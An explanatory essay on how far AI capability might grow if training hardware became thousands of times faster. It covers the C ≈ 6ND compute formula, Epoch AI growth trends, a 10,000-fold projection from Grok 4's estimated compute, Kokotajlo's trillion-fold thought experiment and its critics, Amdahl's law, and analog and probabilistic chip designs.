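# If AI training ran thousands of times faster: projecting capability from hardware speed-ups

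## The question and the terms it needs

Developers train systems such as ChatGPT by having computers process a very large body of text and gradually adjust the system until it predicts that text well. The largest training runs use many thousands of specialised chips for months. The quality of the result depends heavily on how much arithmetic those chips do, so people often ask what AI could do if the chips became thousands or tens of thousands of times faster.

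A training run that lasts 100 days, or 144,000 minutes, would finish in about 14 minutes at 10,000 times the speed. The developer could stop there and have the same model sooner, or keep the chips running for the full 100 days and use 10,000 times as much arithmetic to train one far larger model. The larger model is the more interesting case because finishing early doesn't make the model any better.

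Smaller speed-ups of this kind have already happened. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that the two-week training run of OpenAI's GPT-3, a model from 2020, would take less than two hours on Colossus, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. That is at least 168 times faster. Developers have mostly used such gains for larger training runs.

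### What happens during training

A language model is a long series of multiplications and additions. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters, and the number of parameters, N, is the model's size. Training starts from more or less random parameters, so the model's predictions are useless at first.

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Their dataset of 16.2 billion words contained 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. D denotes the number of tokens in a training run.

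At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. The training software averages these losses to measure the model's overall error. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

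The software then works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase or decrease would have reduced the loss, makes that change, and moves on to the next batch of text. Kaplan and colleagues repeated this 250,000 times in a typical run, with about half a million tokens in each batch.

Differences in loss look small. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the company's recent models, measured on its own test text.

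### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. A training run has a total in FLOP in the way that a journey has a length in kilometres, and the chip's FLOP per second is the speed of travel. The total for one model is its training compute, written C, and for language models a short formula gives it to a good approximation:

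C ≈ 6ND

The 6 in 6ND is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter per token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so each token takes 2N FLOP. The backward pass then works back from the error, calculating two things at each layer: how the loss depends on that layer's parameters, which is used to adjust them, and how the loss depends on that layer's inputs, which is used to continue to the layer before. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each of these calculations takes about as many FLOP as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes 4N, which brings the total to 6N per token, or 6ND for D tokens. Adjusting the parameters adds little because it happens only once per batch.

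Training a small model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 100 million × 2 billion, or 1.2e18 (1.2 × 10¹⁸), FLOP. A chip that sustains 1e14 FLOP per second would need 12,000 seconds, or 3 hours and 20 minutes. A chip 10,000 times faster would need 1.2 seconds.

The same formula works for full-sized models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced *Chinchilla*, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for a total of about 5.9e23 FLOP. Since C depends on the product of N and D, a developer can use the same compute to train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text. *Chinchilla*'s developers calculated that the compute used to train an earlier model, *Gopher*, would have been better used on a model a quarter of the size with four times the tokens. They built *Chinchilla* to test this, and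 it outperformed *Gopher*.

A model's matching data is the number of tokens that makes the best use of a given training compute for a model of that size. *Chinchilla* had 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as an empirical rule of thumb. The formula multiplies parameters by tokens, so with matching data, 10,000 times the compute is only enough for 100 times the parameters and 100 times the tokens.

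C = 6ND is an approximation, and miscounting N or D can put it off by a factor of ten or more. Some of the largest current models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, counts only these active parameters. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters with 22 billion active, so using the full count would overstate its training compute almost elevenfold. If the developer trains on the same text several times, D has to include every pass.

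The formula also omits the work of relating each token to the earlier ones in the passage. By the expressions in Kaplan and colleagues, this work is about 5% of the forward pass's main computation for a model shaped like the largest GPT-2, with passages of 1,024 tokens. With passages a hundred times longer, it would be five times the main computation. The proportion is smaller in wider models. N also has two definitions. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan's team left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary and word positions, while the *Chinchilla* team counted every parameter.

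### From faster chips to greater capability

The usual argument has five links, and each one rests on its own assumption.

1. Chips become faster. The gain has to apply to the arithmetic that training uses, under working conditions. Epoch AI puts the typical output of large training runs at 30% to 50% of the chips' theoretical peak.
2. Training becomes faster by a similar factor. This requires memory, and the connections between chips, to keep pace, because a chip that is waiting for data does no useful work.
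3. Developers use the speed to train larger models on matching data. This assumes that enough suitable data exists.
4. Larger models with more data reach a lower loss. Kaplan and colleagues found smooth improvement, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten), though they expected the curve to flatten eventually. A 10,000-fold projection extends such a curve by four more.
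5. A lower loss brings greater capability. It has done so up to now, but OpenAI acknowledges that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

A shortfall at any step lowers the estimates at every later step. If chips became 10,000 times faster but training runs only 500 times faster, model size would have to be calculated from the 500-fold figure. Engineers can measure chip speed, training time and token counts directly, but capability has no single measure, so the step from loss to capability is the hardest to quantify.

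### Six years or twenty-three

One way to judge the size of a factor of 10,000 is by how many years the field would take to grow that much at recent rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with figures for November 2026, gives two such rates. The training compute of frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. The performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Dividing the logarithm of 10,000 by the logarithm of the yearly factor shows that 10,000-fold growth would take about 5.7 years at the first rate and 23 years at the second.

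| Trend | Growth per year (90% interval) | Years to reach 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× (4× to 6×) | about 6 (5 to 7) |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× (1.36× to 1.66×) | about 23 (18 to 30) |

The faster trend has already produced one such increase. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020.

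Better chips account for only a minor part of that growth. Epoch AI found that since 2018 the number of chips in a training run has risen 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Because these factors multiply, their shares are best compared on a logarithmic scale, on which faster chips supplied roughly a quarter of the growth.

Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and 3.5 times 1.49 is 5.2, very close to the observed growth in compute. The match is partly luck, since the figures cover different periods, but it shows that the difference between 6 years and 23 years comes from rising spending. If spending kept rising at that rate, a 10,000-fold increase in compute would multiply the cost of a run by about 1,300. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost $490 million to train, so a run 1,300 times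 as expensive would cost more than $600 billion. A sudden 10,000-fold improvement in the chips themselves would instead deliver decades of ordinary hardware progress at once, with no need for more chips or longer runs.

Neither trend can safely be assumed to continue. Training runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, because a developer who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake one who started earlier. Epoch AI calculates that, for this reason, runs longer than about nine months stop making sense, and that frontier developers will reach that limit around 2027. Developers could then compensate by using even more chips.

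The 23-year figure is extrapolated from only three years of sales data, and growth over those years was uneven. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. The figures also describe peak performance on specification sheets. However, a longer comparison gives some support for the average. By the same estimates, Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of its P100 from 2016, which also works out at 1.49-fold a year over nine years.

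### A starting point of 5e26 FLOP

A projection needs a baseline training run. The largest run for which Epoch AI listed a compute estimate in mid-2026 was Grok 4, at approximately 5e26 FLOP. That is about 24 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 (2.1e25 FLOP) and about 850 times the figure for *Chinchilla*.

xAI has not published enough about Grok 4 for anyone to apply C = 6ND, so the estimate comes from the hardware. Epoch AI started from what was known about the training of Grok 3, the preceding model, and made assumptions about how far xAI had scaled it up. The result was 246 million hours of work on Nvidia's H100 chip, equivalent to about 100,000 chips running without a break for 100 days. For the total to reach 5e26 FLOP, each chip would have to sustain about 5.6e14 FLOP per second.

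The institute warns of significant uncertainty because xAI's public statements are often vague. Epoch AI's table of models grades the Grok 4 estimate "Speculative", meaning it could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction. Taken literally, that gives a range of 1.6e25 to 1.6e28 FLOP. The lower end would put Grok 4's training compute below GPT-4's, so the grade is best read as a rough warning. The estimate for Grok 3, 4.6e26 FLOP, is close to the one for Grok 4 but offers little independent support, because the Grok 4 estimate builds on it.

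The largest listed run may not be the largest that exists, because the same table has no compute figure for most of the leading models of 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. If frontier compute had kept growing 5-fold a year after Grok 4's release, the largest runs of November 2026 would use around 4e27 FLOP, eight times the Grok 4 estimate. A baseline that far off would matter a good deal in a forecast of next year's models, but it matters less in a projection over four orders of magnitude, where it moves the end point by slightly less than one order of magnitude. Multiplying the Grok 4 estimate by 10,000 gives 5e30 FLOP.

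## Stating the hypothetical: what gets faster and what stays fixed

The figure of 5e30 FLOP assumes that the whole training run speeds up 10,000-fold and that the developer puts the entire gain into one larger model. The phrase "chips 10,000 times faster" does not specify either. People who agree on the size of the speed-up may still make different predictions simply because they have different machines, budgets and training plans in mind.

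### What the phrase leaves open

A speed-up could apply to a chip's arithmetic alone, or also to its memory and its connections to other chips. Suppose arithmetic takes 99 days of a 100-day run and the chips spend the remaining day waiting for data. If only the arithmetic becomes 10,000 times faster, those 99 days shrink to about 14 minutes, but the day of waiting remains, so the whole run is only 99 times faster. Real hardware already improves unevenly. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

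A faster chip may also use more energy or cost more. Epoch AI puts the peak power demand of one H100 at 1,700 watts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the 100,000 H100s of the baseline run would need about 170 megawatts. If the new chips draw no more power than the old ones, that figure stays the same. If each operation still takes as much energy as before, the same number of chips would need 1,700 gigawatts, more than the 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity installed in the United States. Similarly, if each operation still costs as much as before, a run that cost $490 million would cost $4.9 trillion.

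Inference, the running of a trained model to produce answers, could stay at its current speed while training gets faster. The two can already be improved separately, since some companies design chips for inference alone. *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes one such startup, valued at $10.3 billion. A model with 100 times the parameters needs about 100 times the arithmetic per token, so on unimproved chips it would cost about 100 times as much to use. If inference chips also became 10,000 times faster at the same price, each token from the larger model would cost about a hundredth of what a token costs today.

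Algorithms could stay fixed or keep improving. Holding them fixed isolates the effect of the hardware, but the baseline run, Grok 4, shows how much algorithms can matter. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had made. In practice, researchers with 10,000 times the compute would use some of it to look for better algorithms, so a projection that holds algorithms fixed probably understates the gain in capability.

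The projection also depends heavily on whether the speed-up comes overnight or over years. At the recent rate of improvement in performance per dollar, a 10,000-fold gain would take about 23 years. By then developers would also have different algorithms, more data and different budgets, so nobody could tell how much of the result came from the chips. If the change came overnight, a developer would have only the same training text, power supply and staff as the day before.

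Finally, the developer must decide how to use the gain. Besides finishing sooner or training one far larger model, it could train 10,000 models of the present size, or 100 models with 100 times the compute each. Developers already divide their compute among several uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference, and Transformer reports that the big companies use a lot of compute on experiments to find the best training methods. A developer that used nine tenths of a 10,000-fold gain for experiments and inference would have 5e29 FLOP for its final run instead of 5e30.

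### A trillion times faster

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, took the hypothetical much further. (OOM stands for order of magnitude.) A "Compute Fairy" visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster, while researchers go on having the ideas they actually had up to 2020. Where OpenAI used about 1e23 FLOP to train GPT-3, it now uses 1e35. Kokotajlo later added that memory, bandwidth and all the other ingredients of compute improve by the same factor. He then sketched five projects that might use up such a budget:

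- OmegaStar scales up AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game *StarCraft*, until it has about as many parameters as a human brain has connections. It trains on all 30,000 games in the Steam online store, and on predicting text.
- Amp(GPT-7) is a language model with 1e17 parameters, trained on 1e17 pieces of text, audio and video. Thousands of calls to the model work together like the departments of a bureaucracy, and an evolutionary search picks out the arrangements that perform best.
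- Crystal Nights reruns evolution in a simulated world. An existing estimate put the cost at 1e41 FLOP, so the designers would have to be a million times more efficient than nature, for instance by starting with large-brained animals and breeding them for intelligence.
- Skunkworks spends a million times more compute on engineering simulations, which makes them much more detailed, and uses them to test 1,000 variants of a design over 1,000 generations. NASA has flown antennas that a much smaller search of this kind produced.
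- Neuromorph simulates a scanned human brain, fills in the unknown details at random, and tries 100,000 generations of 100,000 such brains in the hope that some become intelligent.

Kokotajlo asked how likely it was that somebody in this hypothetical world would build transformative AI by the end of 2020. He meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He answered 90%, and would have said 99% if he hadn't allowed for unknowns and other people's judgement.

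The hypothetical was meant to isolate one disagreement about when such AI will arrive. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had based her forecast, the most detailed then available, on the compute needed to train a transformative model with existing knowledge. Kokotajlo read her as giving even odds that 1e35 FLOP would be enough. He calculated that raising those odds to 80% would move her median date from about 2050 to about 2040, and he thought his other objections to her forecast made little difference. The Compute Fairy turns this disagreement into a question people can answer without first agreeing on chip prices or future budgets.

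Some of the arithmetic is loose. By C = 6ND, training GPT-7 would take 6e34 FLOP, which is more than half the budget, but Kokotajlo counted 1e34. The evolutionary search then runs 50,000 bureaucracies for 50,000 generations, with 100 million calls for each bureaucracy in each generation. Kokotajlo allowed six FLOP per parameter for each call. A commenter pointed out that running a model takes only two, because there is no backward pass, and that Kokotajlo had treated each call as a single token. At two FLOP per parameter, the search takes 5e34 FLOP. If each call also uses 1,000 tokens, it takes 5e37, or 500 times the whole budget. The search would have to shrink by that much, and we can't tell from the post whether the smaller version would still work.

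A reader who reviewed the post made a broader form of this complaint. The reviewer praised Kokotajlo for fixing the amount of compute and asking what people could build with it, whereas forecasters tend to pick a technology and work out how much compute it needs. But the reviewer objected that his examples describe the inputs and never the results. Anyone could run the same kind of evolutionary search with GPT-3 on a smaller scale, and the post doesn't explain what 50,000 generations would achieve that 1,600 would not. Kokotajlo largely accepted this. He had left out the supporting arguments partly for lack of space and partly because he was reluctant to publish detailed designs for powerful AI. Those arguments would have extrapolated from the measured improvement of existing systems to larger ones, which requires a scaling law and some link between that law and useful abilities.

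Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, tested Neuromorph with a calculation in the post's comments. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Simulating them for a day takes about 3e13 FLOP at the 1.2 million FLOP per neuron per second that Kokotajlo assumed. A search through 100 generations of 100 worms would take 3e17 FLOP, which cost about $3 at the time. Shah argued that if Neuromorph worked, somebody should already have produced a convincing simulated worm.

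Kokotajlo replied that worms may be unusually hard to simulate for their size. Genes could specify each of a worm's 302 neurons separately, but a human brain has far too many neurons for that, so they must follow more general rules. He also needed only something that worked, not a faithful copy of a brain. Shah answered that simulating a worm would cost only $300 even if it were 100 times harder. He worried more about how many details Neuromorph leaves open, such as how the neurons connect and how signals from the outside world reach them. A search over these details could exhaust any budget. Kokotajlo thought the search would more likely find something at least as good as an ordinary neural network of the same size.

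Both men acknowledged that they hadn't studied the worm research closely, so their exchange provides little evidence about brains. It does suggest a useful check for any project said to need faster computers. If existing computers can run a small version and it still doesn't work, the project probably needs something besides more compute.

Adam also criticized the premise itself in *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"*, written with Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret. He accepted that the five projects would be worrying if anybody could run them, but he found no argument that a trillion-fold increase in compute could come soon. Kokotajlo had excluded new ideas in software while relying on several breakthroughs in hardware. In Adam's view, the later addition of memory and bandwidth left the premise "almost impossible to satisfy", because bandwidth improves much more slowly than arithmetic.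 He asked for a rough estimate of how much of each resource the projects need. He also noted that the post could backfire, since readers convinced that transformative AI takes 1e35 FLOP may conclude that it is a long way off.

These objections weaken the post as a forecast more than as a way of locating a disagreement, because the premise doesn't have to be achievable for the second purpose. Kokotajlo drew the same distinction when another commenter, Abram Demski, asked about pace. Demski estimated that twelve orders of magnitude would take about 75 years at the long-run rate of hardware progress, but only about 12 years at the rate of the AI boom of the 2010s. Kokotajlo answered that how much compute is enough and how soon it arrives are separate questions. He expected compute to grow by about two orders of magnitude a decade, plus whatever rising budgets added.

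After more discussion he lowered his 90% to 80%. The other 20% covered ways a trillion-fold increase might fall short. He put the chance that scaling laws break within the first six orders of magnitude at perhaps 20%, but gave this only about five points because three of his projects don't rely on such laws. He gave another ten to the possibility that the tasks that matter most require practice on long assignments, which would make training take far more compute. The last five were for unknowns, including a shortage of data. Five points seems too little for the language-model project at least, because its 1e17 pieces of data would be five times the top of the range that Epoch AI later estimated for all the text, images and video usable for training by 2030.

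The running example's 5e30 FLOP is about seven orders of magnitude more than GPT-3's training compute, which is a little over halfway to the Compute Fairy's budget on a log scale. Kokotajlo thought he could have made much the same point with six orders of magnitude, but not with three.

### Ten thousand times GPT-4

In 2024, Epoch AI studied the same 10,000-fold increase, measured from GPT-4, without assuming a sudden change in hardware. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch examined whether that could continue to 2030. It concluded that training runs of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then if developers were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Fourfold annual growth from the release of Grok 4 would reach 2e29 FLOP in late 2029, so the projection is still on schedule. The running example starts from a larger model than GPT-4, so its 5e30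 FLOP is 25 times Epoch's figure.

The study's result is an amount of compute, which Epoch AI illustrated by comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4. GPT-2 took about 2e21 FLOP to train and GPT-4 about 2e25, so a run of 2e29 FLOP would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. GPT-2, from 2019, could produce rudimentary text, while GPT-4, from 2023, could solve fairly sophisticated problems. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hardware, because developers also improved their methods during those four years. Epoch AI notes that techniques applied after the main training run can add a lot of capability. The comparison is therefore a better guide to a future in which methods keep improving than to one in which they stay fixed.

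Better chips account for only a small part of the increase in compute in this projection. Epoch AI compared a run of 2e29 FLOP with the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 5,000 times less compute and needed 27 megawatts. It expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. The remaining factor of about 200 has to come from more chips and more electricity, which brings the power needed to about 6 gigawatts. In the running example, better chips alone provide the entire 10,000-fold increase.

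That difference changes which obstacles matter. Epoch AI considered four: power, chip production, data, and latency, the delay that accumulates because some steps in training must wait for others to finish. It expected power to be the tightest limit, allowing runs of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP with data centres spread across the United States, followed by chip production, allowing 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP. A run of 5e30 FLOP on ordinary 2030 hardware would therefore need more power than the study projects, and as many chips as its most optimistic estimate.

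With chips that do 10,000 times the work for the same energy, 100,000 chips and 170 megawatts would be enough, so both of these obstacles, which worried developers most, largely disappear. That would expose two limits that had seemed remote or uncertain, the supply of text and latency. The supply of text does not grow, and the larger model needs 100 times as much of it. Latency may not improve either, because a signal between two chips can take just as long however fast they calculate. Most of the remedies Epoch AI lists involve the network, the batch size or the number of layers in the model. Epoch AI estimates that latency would start to limit training somewhere between 3e30 and 1e32 FLOP, and the running example falls just inside that range.

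### Tenfold steps in effective compute

Ryan Greenblatt's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Redwood Research, 2025) starts from a different quantity, effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result with a tenth of the arithmetic, effective compute rises tenfold on the same chips. Greenblatt focused on the first year after AI systems take over all AI research at a company, when he expected software alone to raise effective compute by about six orders of magnitude.

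He measured the outcome by how many copies of the AI a company can run, how fast they work, and where each would rank among human professionals. These measures come closer to a practical answer than a total in FLOP. But he called the exercise speculative, and he assumed a starting point at which AI already matches some of the best human researchers, with the equivalent of 20,000 copies working at 50 times human speed, so his conversion rates can't be applied directly to a run like Grok 4's. He also divided the gain between better, faster and more numerous copies, whereas the running example puts all of it into a better model.

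If algorithms are frozen, a 10,000-fold increase in training compute is also a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. Greenblatt estimated that hardware, spending and algorithms together have recently increased effective compute about 15-fold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase would take 3.4 years, compared with 5.7 years from growth in training compute alone. Gains from compute and algorithms aren't fully equivalent, though, because a better algorithm may learn more from the text a developer already has, while a faster chip only makes it possible to process more text.

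### From the headline to the level of intelligence

Popular versions of the question tend to go directly from a faster chip to a smarter machine, sometimes by the same factor. They usually leave out data and what the developer does with the gain, and "10,000 times smarter" has no agreed meaning. Comparisons with brains are a little more careful but have a similar weakness. Kokotajlo remarked that AlphaStar had about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee's brain has connections. By the same count, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would match the connections in well over a hundred honeybee brains, but this doesn't show that GPT-3 can write an essay or that it can't find a flower.

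Commercial announcements usually specify what has improved, but readers can easily miss it. IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026) describes a Dutch company's inference chip, whose selling point is low power consumption. A reader who took the headline to mean 100 times faster training would overestimate the speed-up by a factor of 100. Such a chip could still help training indirectly by taking over work from other chips. If a developer used half its compute for inference and moved all of that work to the new chips, it would have twice as much compute for training.

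### A template

Most of these misunderstandings disappear if the person asking writes down the terms first. The table does this for the running example.

| What to state | Running example |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 5e26 FLOP, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips for 100 days |
| What gets faster | Arithmetic, memory and communication between chips, all 10,000-fold |
| Energy and price | The same per chip as before |
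| Inference | Speeds up by the same factor |
| Algorithms | Unchanged |
| Data | No new supply; the developer has to find 100 times as many tokens |
| Budget | The same number of chips for the same 100 days |
| Timing | Overnight |
| Use of the gain | One larger model, trained on matching data |
| Measure of the outcome | Loss first, then performance on tasks |

The second row uses the most generous assumption. If memory or communication did not keep up, the delivered speed-up (how many times sooner the whole run finishes) might be only 500. The larger run would then total 2.5e29 FLOP, close to what Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 without any breakthrough in chips.

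## From a faster chip to a faster training run

A chip advertised as 10,000 times faster will rarely make a training run 10,000 times faster. The figure may describe something other than training speed. Even if it does describe training, delays elsewhere in the run can reduce the actual speed-up by a factor of ten or a thousand.

### What the headline number compares

A speed-up is a ratio, so a reader needs to know which chip and which operation the developer used for the comparison. The reader also needs to know whether the figure refers to training or inference, whether it refers to speed or energy, and whether it comes from a measurement or a simulation.

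Two claims of roughly this size show how much these details vary. Gokmen and Vlasov (2016), both then at IBM, estimated in *Acceleration of Deep Neural Network Training with Resistive Cross-Point Devices* that an analog chip could train neural networks 30,000 times faster than existing processors. Extropic's *Thermodynamic Computing From Zero to One* (2025) announced a type of hardware that could be 10,000 times more energy-efficient than graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train most large models.

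| | Gokmen and Vlasov | Extropic |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | 30,000 times faster | 10,000 times less energy |
| Compared with | A 12-core IBM processor | Conventional image generators on a GPU |
| Operation | Multiplying by the parameters and adjusting them | Generating one small black-and-white image |
| Training or inference | Training | Inference |
| Evidence | Circuit calculations and a simulated small network | A simulated chip and one measured circuit |

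The choice of baseline alone can change such a figure several times over. Gokmen and Vlasov's comparison includes a GPU, Nvidia's Tesla K40, which was 6.4 times faster than the IBM processor. Their design would be about 4,900 times faster than the K40.

A new design's advantage also shrinks as conventional chips improve. The 2016 design would perform 21,000 trillion operations per second. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) puts the peak of Nvidia's H100 at about 2,000 trillion in 8-bit arithmetic, which is roughly as precise as the analog design. A chip built today to the 2016 specification would therefore be about ten times as fast as an H100.

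A measured speed-up can also come partly from the number format. Epoch AI notes that the H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. A company that tests its new chip at 8 bits and the old one at 16 gets a factor of about two from the format alone.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose the headline figure survives these checks and a new chip really does perform its operation 10,000 times faster. Whatever doesn't improve still limits the overall gain, as in the earlier example where one day of waiting held a 100-day run to a 99-fold speed-up. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the general relationship. If a fraction p of the original time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

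whole speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 99.9% and s = 10,000, the unaccelerated part takes 0.001 of the original time. The accelerated part takes 0.999/10,000, or about 0.0001. Together they take about 0.0011 of the original time, so the step is about 909 times faster.

| Share of the step that becomes 10,000 times faster | Speed-up of the whole step |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 909 |
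| 99.99% | 5,000 |

Beyond a certain point, a faster chip hardly helps. In the 99.9% case, making the chip another ten times faster would raise the overall gain only from 909-fold to 990-fold. To get a 9,000-fold gain from a 10,000-fold chip, a developer would have to limit all the work the chip doesn't speed up to about 1.6 minutes of a 100-day run.

This form of the law assumes that delays add to the time spent on arithmetic. But engineers usually arrange for a chip to fetch its next data while it works on the current data, so a delay may add no time. Suppose fetching takes 40% as long as the arithmetic and overlaps with it completely. If the arithmetic becomes 10,000 times faster, the step still takes as long as the fetching, so it is only 2.5 times faster. A developer therefore can't work out the gain from a far faster chip by looking at how busy present chips are.

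### IBM's analog arrays

An ordinary chip keeps a model's parameters in memory and moves them to its arithmetic circuits for each calculation. Gokmen and Vlasov proposed doing the arithmetic where the parameters are stored. Their array is a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 wires with a small resistive device at each crossing, and the device's conductance (how easily current flows through it) represents a parameter. A voltage on a row drives a current through each device in proportion to its conductance, and the currents add up along the columns. The array multiplies 4,096 inputs by nearly 17 million parameters in one operation, which they estimated would take 80 nanoseconds. Applying voltages to the columns instead performs the multiplication that carries the error back through the model.

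Adjusting the parameters was the hard part. The correction to each parameter is proportional to the signal entering its row multiplied by the error returning along its column. Gokmen and Vlasov proposed converting both numbers into random pulse trains, with more pulses for a larger number. A device changes its conductance only when pulses from its row and column coincide, and the number of coincidences is, on average, proportional to the product of the two numbers. All 17 million devices would change together in 20 nanoseconds.

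A single array would be about 100,000 times more efficient than the processors of the day. A whole chip gains less because digital circuits must still handle the signals that pass between arrays. With ordinary processor cores doing this, a chip could run only 12 arrays within its power limit, and its advantage over the IBM processor fell to 7,400-fold. The more efficient cores of a GPU allowed 50 arrays, which gave the headline figure. A third design had 100 arrays and could hold a network of almost 1.7 billion parameters, but its single core could serve only one array at a time. This design was 620 times faster than the IBM processor and about 98 times faster than the K40.

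Gokmen and Vlasov had no finished device to test, so they simulated training to find out how imperfect a device could be. Their simulated network had about 235,000 parameters and learned to recognise handwritten digits from 60,000 examples. They added one imperfection at a time and recorded how severe it could become before the error rate rose 0.3 percentage points above the 2.0% achieved with perfect arithmetic. The network tolerated a lot of random variation, but upward and downward changes in conductance had to match to within 5%. When every imperfection was set to its individual limit at once, the error rate reached 5.0%, so the final specification is stricter and allows devices to differ in this balance by only 2%.

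The two researchers used this evidence to envision clusters of such chips that would handle trillions of parameters, for instance to translate between all the world's languages. Going from 235,000 parameters to trillions means scaling up several million times, which the digit experiment did not test.

Ten years later the evidence is considerably better, though it still comes from simulation. *Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, September 2026) reported simulated training of five Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The simulations used matching data from the web and modelled the devices on laboratory measurements of an electrochemical memory. The largest Transformer had 123.6 million parameters, making it more than 500 times the size of the 2016 network. Most earlier analog training studies had stopped at a few million parameters. A trillion-parameter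 model would still be about 8,000 times larger than the largest Transformer in the paper.

Wu and colleagues had to give up part of the original idea to get this far. Their analog arrays perform the forward multiplication and carry the error back, but digital circuits calculate and accumulate the correction to each parameter, because corrections from different pieces of text largely cancel. If one piece gives a correction of +10.0 and another gives −9.9, the sum is 0.1, and a small rounding error in either number can wipe it out. In a digital test, storing parameters or intermediate signals with only 8 bits did almost no harm, but doing the same to the corrections badly damaged training. Writing to the devices also adds errors, so the digital circuits accumulate small corrections until they amount to at least one pulse.

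This compromise greatly reduces the speed-up because the pulse scheme had removed so much work. For each training example, the 2016 array needed only 8,192 pulse trains, one per row and column, and the devices formed all 17 million products. A digital circuit has to calculate those products. This calculation accounts for 2 of the 6 FLOP that training takes per parameter per token. If the digital circuits ran no faster than today's chips, the whole step could run at most three times faster, even with infinitely fast analog arrays.

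In the simulations, loss fell in proportion to N^−0.231 for analog training and N^−0.238 for digital training. A tenfold increase in parameters therefore cut the loss by 41% with analog training and 42% with digital, so analog training seems to benefit from scale almost as much as digital training does. However, the analog models had a higher loss at every size, and the exponents don't suggest that the gap would close. Wu and colleagues ran each of the main experiments only once, so the small difference between the exponents may be chance.

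The developers have a reasonable case for continuing. Moving data takes much of the time and energy in training, and analog arrays avoid a good deal of it. Other groups have reported that such arrays are tens or hundreds of times more energy efficient. The 2026 results also remove one serious doubt, because the new method trained all of the models. An earlier analog method, tried on three of the smaller ones, ended with losses of about 10.8, which is what random guessing among 50,000 tokens would give. But the simulations leave out the time and energy needed to convert signals between analog and digital form, and the researchers claim feasibility rather than a proven hardware advantage. Projections therefore can't yet justify assuming that this technology delivers a 30,000-fold speed-up, or even a 100-fold one.

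### Ten thousand times less energy

Extropic argues that most of the energy a conventional processor uses goes into charging the wires that carry information around the chip, and that the energy this takes has barely fallen in a decade. Its chip would consist of many simple circuits, each producing a random 0 or 1 with odds that depend on its neighbours, so signals would travel only a short way. The company also argues that today's AI methods developed as they did because GPUs happened to be available, and that different hardware could favour different methods.

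The 10,000-fold figure comes from the company's technical paper, *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes an image generator that starts from random dots and removes the noise in up to eight stages. The researchers trained it on Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of clothing, which they reduced to pure black and white. They built and measured the circuit that produces random bits, but simulated the rest of the chip on GPUs.

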